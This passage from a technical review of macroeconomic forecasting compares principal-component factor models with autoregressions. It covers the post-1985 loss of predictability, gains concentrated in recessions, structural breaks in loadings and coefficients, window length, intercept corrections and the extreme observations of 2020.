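| Core consumer prices | 1970–1998 | – | – | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Consumption deflator | 1970–1998 | – | – | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Producer prices | 1970–1998 | – | – | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Price group (18 series) | 1999–2024 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
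| Federal funds rate | 1999–2024 | 1.58 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.04 | – |
| Interest and exchange rates | 1999–2024 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.04 | – |
| Money and credit | 1999–2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | – |
| Share prices | 1999–2024 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 | – |

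## Recessions, calm periods and structural breaks

An average MSE gives the most weight to the periods with the largest errors, which are usually recessions and volatile decades. A factor model can therefore have a lower average MSE than the autoregression because of a few turbulent years, even if it is less accurate most of the time.

### The loss of predictability after 1985

Output and inflation in the United States became much more stable in the mid-1980s, a change that economists call the Great Moderation. D’Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2009), in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, compared forecasts from before and after it, using 131 monthly series and re-estimating every model on the latest ten years of data. They report MSEs relative to a naive forecast, which is simply a constant for each transformed target. Dividing the factor model's figure by the autoregression's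 gives these relative MSEs:

| Target | 1971–84: 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 1985–2002: 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial production | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| Payroll employment | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Personal income | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
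| Consumer prices | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 1.04 | 1.21 | 1.29 |

Before 1985, the factors roughly halved the mean squared error of year-ahead forecasts for industrial production and consumer prices, but afterwards they made both forecasts worse. Only for unemployment did the factors still help at every horizon. D'Agostino and colleagues count payrolls as still predictable because the models kept beating the naive forecast, but after 1985 the autoregression beat the naive forecast by more than the factor model did.

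For industrial production a year ahead, the relative MSE over the whole test, from 1970 to 2003, is 0.66, a clear improvement on the autoregression, but this average hides the differences between periods. The years 1971 to 1984 account for 44% of the months in the two sub-periods but about 74% of the autoregression's squared errors, so they largely determine the result.

The factor model's MSE for industrial production fell from about 19 to 14, but the autoregression's fell further, from 41 to 11. The problem was not specific to principal components, because professional forecasters also lost most or all of their advantage. The MSE of the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts four quarters ahead, relative to that of a naive forecast, rose from 0.23 in 1975–84 to 1.18 in 1985–99. For output, the ratio rose from 0.42 to 0.89.

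To find the cause, D'Agostino and colleagues fitted a vector autoregression to three factors and each target in both periods. They then simulated economies with each combination of the two periods' coefficients and shock variances. For consumer prices, the MSE relative to the naive forecast was 0.42 with early coefficients and variances, and 1.03 with later ones. Early coefficients with later variances gave 0.49, and later coefficients with early variances gave 0.90. Most of the loss in relative accuracy therefore seems to come from changed coefficients, although unemployment showed no such pattern. According to an earlier version of *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, the gap between long and short interest rates stopped predicting real activity, and real activity, especially housing, stopped predicting inflation.

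Another possible explanation is that factors help mainly in recessions. By the NBER's dates, the economy was in recession for about 23% of the months in 1971–84 but only 7% in 1985–2002. If so, factors would look useless in a calm period, and coefficients estimated on that period would also differ. The simulations cannot distinguish this explanation from a permanent change in the economy.

### Gains concentrated in recessions

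Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, tested several models of American GDP growth using the data available at each date, and scored recessions and expansions separately. According to Siliverstovs (2017), in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time*, their forecasts covered 76 quarters from 1992 to 2010, 11 of them in recession. In expansions, the best models were only about as accurate as an autoregression with two lags. In recessions, only the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters and a factor model that switches between expansion and recession states were significantly more accurate than the autoregression. An ordinary factor model has no such switch, so this result provides little evidence about principal components.

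Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters*, published in 2021 as *State-dependent evaluation of predictive ability*, provide the more direct test. They forecast 216 quarterly American series from 1985 to 2018, comparing a model with five principal components with an autoregression with four lags. These are relative RMSEs:

| Target | 1 quarter: all | Expansions | Recessions | 4 quarters: all | Expansions | Recessions |
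| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP | 1.02 | 1.17 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.23 | 0.76 |
| Consumption | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Private investment | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Hours worked | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| Consumer prices | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

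For GDP a year ahead, the factor model's RMSE was 9% lower than the autoregression's overall but 23% higher in expansions. At this horizon, Siliverstovs and Wochner extended each recession by three quarters, because growth over four quarters still includes the slump, so 23 of the 131 quarters count as recession. The RMSE ratios for the full sample, expansions and recessions imply that these 23 quarters produced about 73% of the autoregression's sum of squared errors.

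Four quarters ahead, the factor model beat the autoregression for 69% of the series in recessions and 25% in expansions. One quarter ahead, the shares were 62% and 39%. Consumer prices were an exception, because the factor model did worst on them in recessions.

A one-factor model forecast almost all series better than the five-factor model during expansions. This fits the earlier arithmetic on estimation error, since the four extra coefficients add the same error in every quarter but help the forecast only when the economy moves sharply.

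An autoregression's forecasts cannot reflect a recession until it appears in the target's own published figures. A factor also draws on orders, surveys, unemployment claims and share prices, some of which fall earlier or are published sooner. Other models that use more than the target's own past have the same advantage. In *Forecasting GDP growth with NIPA aggregates*, simple forecasts based on components of spending beat an autoregression mostly in recessions, with modest gains in expansions. Siliverstovs tested a model with 12 monthly indicators on real-time data from 1985 to 2011. Most of the evidence in its favour came from the 14 recession quarters out of 107, particularly those of 2007–09.

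Results split between recessions and expansions call for caution for two reasons. First, 1985 to 2018 contained only three recessions, although starting the forecasts in 1980, which adds two more, gave similar results. Second, quarters are classed as recessions because the economy did badly in them, so any model that tends to forecast lower growth will look good in those quarters, while its false alarms count against it in expansions. Forecasters can't use recession dates to choose a model at the time, because the NBER announces them months later. The split helps show where gains come from, but the average over all quarters is still the fair score for a model used all the time. The 1999–2024 real-time comparison doesn't help here, because its reported gains at turning points are for MACROCAST, not the factor model.

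### Euro-area GDP before and during the financial crisis

Hindrayanto and colleagues also split their European test, at the start of 2008. The autoregression's MSE for euro-area growth one quarter ahead was 0.21 before the split and 1.23 after it. The table gives MSE relative to that autoregression, averaged over models with one to four factors:

| Model and period | Euro area | Germany | France | Italy | Spain | Netherlands |
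| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal components, 1992–2007 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| Principal components, 2008–12 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Two-step Kalman filter, 1992–2007 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 1.19 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Two-step Kalman filter, 2008–12 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Collapsed model, 1992–2007 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
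| Collapsed model, 2008–12 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Before the crisis, principal components clearly helped only in Italy. During the crisis, they beat the autoregression everywhere except Germany. The two Kalman filter models, which use the latest monthly data, reduced the euro-area MSE by 23% and 32% in the calm years, so factor models can be useful outside a crisis too. The crisis results cover only 20 quarters and use revised data.

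The contrast was greatest for estimates of the quarter that had just ended, when most of its monthly data had been published but its GDP figure had not. For the euro area, the collapsed model's relative MSE was 0.59 before 2008 and 0.23 afterwards.

The ranking of factor methods can also change with the period. *Dynamic factor model with infinite-dimensional factor space* (Forni, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2018) compares three methods on monthly American data. The newest forecast both industrial production and inflation significantly better than the other two during the Great Moderation. Over the full sample, which includes the 2007–09 recession, it was the worst of the three for industrial production.

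### Breaks in the loadings and in the forecasting equation

A structural break can change the factor loadings, the coefficients of the forecasting equation, or both. Averaging over many series gives some protection against changes in the loadings but none against changes in the forecasting coefficients.

Suppose the loading of series i in period t is λ(i) + d(i,t), where d is its drift away from its average value. Then

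x(i,t) = λ(i) F(t) + d(i,t) F(t) + e(i,t).

The middle term behaves like additional idiosyncratic noise. With 120 series, loadings of 1 and independent drifts with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average drift has a standard deviation of 0.4/√120 = 0.04. The estimated factor is then typically only 4% too large or too small, even though many individual loadings are off by 40%. If all the loadings drift together, averaging does not reduce the error.

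Brandon Bates and colleagues proved in 2013 that principal components still recover the factors under larger instabilities than earlier theory had allowed. In their simulations, unstable loadings had a limited effect on the estimated factors and forecasts but a larger one on the estimated number of factors. These results are more reassuring than those of Banerjee and colleagues, who found that drifting loadings did the most damage, but who simulated panels of 30 periods with very large drifts.

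The target is a single series, so a change in its coefficient does not average out. If γ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the forecast will respond too strongly to the factor however many series the panel contains. This suggests using different samples to estimate the factors and the forecasting coefficients. Stock and Watson (2009), in *Forecasting in Dynamic Factor Models Subject to Structural Instability*, examined US data from 1960 to 2007 and found clear evidence that many loadings changed around 1984. Factors estimated from the full sample were still preferable to factors estimated separately from the years before and after the break. Stock and Watson recommend estimating the factors on all the data, and the forecasting coefficients on recent data or with a method that lets them change over time.

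### When a break looks like another factor

A large break that affects many loadings in different ways does not average out. Suppose there is one factor, with loadings λ(i) before the break and λ(i) + δ(i) after it. Define G(t) as zero before the break and equal to F(t) afterwards. The panel then follows

x(i,t) = λ(i) F(t) + δ(i) G(t) + e(i,t)

in every period. This is a model with two factors and constant loadings, so principal components will find two factors where the economy has one. Breitung and Eickmeier (2011), in *Testing for structural breaks in dynamic factor models*, showed that such breaks can greatly inflate the number of factors that information criteria select. The exception is a break that changes all the loadings by the same proportion, which looks like a change in the factor's volatility.

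Suppose 120 series all have a loading of 1 on a single factor, and half of them stop responding to it midway through the sample. The covariance matrix of the common components then has two nonzero eigenvalues, 78.5 and 11.5, so the second component explains 13% of their variance. The first component's relation to the factor also changes, because the same factor value produces a first component only 62% as large after the break as before it.

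If the forecaster keeps only that component, the break in the loadings also causes a break in the forecasting equation. The component's coefficient has to rise by 62% after the break to give the same forecast, even if the target's true response never changed. Keeping both components solves this because a fixed combination of them recovers the true factor in both periods, but it requires estimating an extra coefficient.

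### Old data or a short window

After a break, the old data in a recursive window bias the coefficient estimates, while a rolling window makes them noisier. In an example with 60 quarters of data, one coefficient changed 20 quarters ago. The equation has a constant and three other coefficients. The predictors are uncorrelated, and each predictor and the regression error has a variance of 1.

With all 60 quarters, two thirds of the observations come from before the break, so the estimated coefficient is wrong by two thirds of the change. If the change is Δ, this bias adds (2/3)²Δ² to the MSE, and estimation error adds 4/60 under the k/T rule. A window of 20 quarters has no bias, but its estimation error adds 4/20. In a window of 30 quarters, one third of the observations come from before the break, so bias and estimation error together add (1/3)²Δ² + 4/30.

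| Change in the coefficient (Δ) | Added MSE, all 60 quarters | Last 30 | Last 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Discarding all the old data is better than keeping all of it only if the coefficient changed by more than 0.55. A factor with a coefficient of 0.55 would explain 23% of the target's variance, so even a very useful factor would have to lose all its predictive power before the shortest window became better than the full sample. The window of 30 quarters, which includes some data from before the break, is the best choice for a change of 0.6. Forecasters usually don't know the date or size of the break, but they could average forecasts from several windows.

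Using all 60 quarters to extract the factors, and only the last 20 or 30 to estimate the forecasting equation, keeps the loadings precise. But it doesn't reduce the estimation error in the table, so in a short sample it only makes sense with very few factors and lags.

The evidence on rolling windows is mixed. Eickmeier and Ziegler's meta-analysis linked them to clearly better factor forecasts. But D'Agostino and colleagues used ten-year rolling windows, and their factor model still lost its advantage after 1985. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2005) reached the same conclusion with recursive windows in an earlier version of the study. Dropping older data cannot help if the new relationship is too weak to be worth estimating.

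### Intercept corrections and tests for change points

Intercept corrections are meant for shifts in the target's average, as when inflation settles at a lower level. If the average has moved by μ, the uncorrected forecast one quarter ahead has an MSE of σ² + μ², where σ² is the variance of the random part of the error. Adding the latest forecast error to the forecast removes the μ² but adds that error's random part, so the MSE becomes 2σ². The correction therefore lowers the MSE only if the shift is larger than σ.

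Adding half the latest error to the forecast, instead of all of it, introduces less noise. The MSE is then 1.25σ² + μ²/4, which is an improvement over no correction if μ exceeds 0.58σ. If the shift happened at least four quarters ago, adding the average of the last four errors removes all of the bias and also adds only 0.25σ² to the MSE. Corrections worked well for Slovenian core inflation, where the shift was large compared with the quarterly noise, but adding the full latest error would double the MSE of an unbiased forecast.

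The forecaster can also test for a break before reacting to one. In the simplest test, the forecaster estimates the coefficient separately before and after a suspected date and compares the two estimates. In the example with 60 quarters, the difference has a standard error of √(1/40 + 1/20) = 0.27, so a 5% test at the correct date would detect a change of 0.54 about half the time. If the date is unknown, the forecaster usually tests every possible date and takes the largest statistic. Because one of many statistics will often be large by chance, the threshold rises from about 2 standard errors to about 3, and the change has to be about 0.8 to be detected half the time.

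The test therefore misses many breaks large enough to justify a shorter window. Researchers also usually exclude the first and last 15% of dates, here nine quarters at each end, so the test cannot find a break in the past two years, when the forecaster most needs to know about it. In a short sample, comparing recent forecast errors from long and short windows is better than waiting for a significant test result. A significant result is then a further reason to shift weight towards the short window.

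Breitung and Eickmeier's tests check for breaks in the loadings. Testing 120 loadings at the 5% level would produce about six rejections even if nothing had changed, so a few rejections are not by themselves evidence of a break. *Forecasting in factor augmented regressions under structural change* cites studies of breaks in the factor model, the forecasting equation or both, but notes that these studies concern in-sample estimation, not forecasts.

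### The extreme observations of 2020

A few months of pandemic data can outweigh years of ordinary data when a factor model is estimated. Suppose a panel has 120 months, and the factor has mean 0 and variance 1 in every month except April 2020, when its value is −15. April 2020 contributes 225 to the factor's sum of squares and the other 119 months together contribute about 119, so April 2020 supplies 65% of the total. The estimated loadings then mostly measure how far each series fell in that month.

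The forecasting equation has the same problem. Suppose the target normally rises by 0.4 for each unit of the factor, but rebounds after April 2020 by 0.5 for each unit that the factor fell. Least squares weights the two slopes by their share of the sum of squares:

0.35 × 0.4 + 0.65 × (−0.5) = −0.19.

One month has reversed the sign of the coefficient, and the model now forecasts faster growth whenever the economy weakens.

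Dropping April 2020 restores the slope to 0.4, and down-weighting it gives almost the same result. If the forecaster assumes that the error in that month had a standard deviation 15 times the normal one, the month gets a weight of 1/225 and the slope is 0.39. The two approaches differ mainly in their forecast intervals. A forecaster who drops the pandemic data computes σ from ordinary months alone, as if nothing similar could happen again.

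The best evidence on how to handle the extreme months of the pandemic comes from vector autoregressions rather than factor models. Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri (2022) modelled the jump in volatility that began in March 2020. They found that dropping the extreme months may be acceptable for estimating the coefficients but vastly understates the uncertainty of forecasts. Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song (2021) excluded a few crisis months from estimation. Their forecasts were poor for the second quarter of 2020, but later ones were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters. Excluding the extreme months therefore seems good enough for point forecasts.

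Dropping even a few quarters from a short sample can remove a large share of the observations. Suppose a forecaster excludes the second and third quarters of 2020 from an equation that predicts growth over the next four quarters using the current value and one lag of each predictor. Those two quarters affect the outcomes of forecasts made from the second quarter of 2019 to the second quarter of 2020, and the predictors of forecasts made from the second to the fourth quarter of 2020. Excluding them therefore removes seven of the 35 usable pairs of outcomes and predictors in a sample of 40 quarters. Down-weighting volatile quarters instead keeps a little of their information and avoids an arbitrary choice of which ones count as extreme, but the forecaster has to estimate how volatile each quarter was.

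A third option is to model the pandemic as a separate factor, so that the ordinary factors do not have to account for the lockdowns. But a factor that is active for only a few months leaves almost no data for estimating its effect on the target. In a short panel, adding this factor would have much the same effect as dropping those months, but would require estimating more coefficients.

None of these methods solves the problem of extreme values when forecasting. In May 2020, a model with an undistorted coefficient of 0.4 and a factor of −15 would still have forecast a further collapse, just before the economy began to rebound. The forecaster has to limit the factor's value or override the model using information from outside the panel, such as the dates when lockdowns will end.
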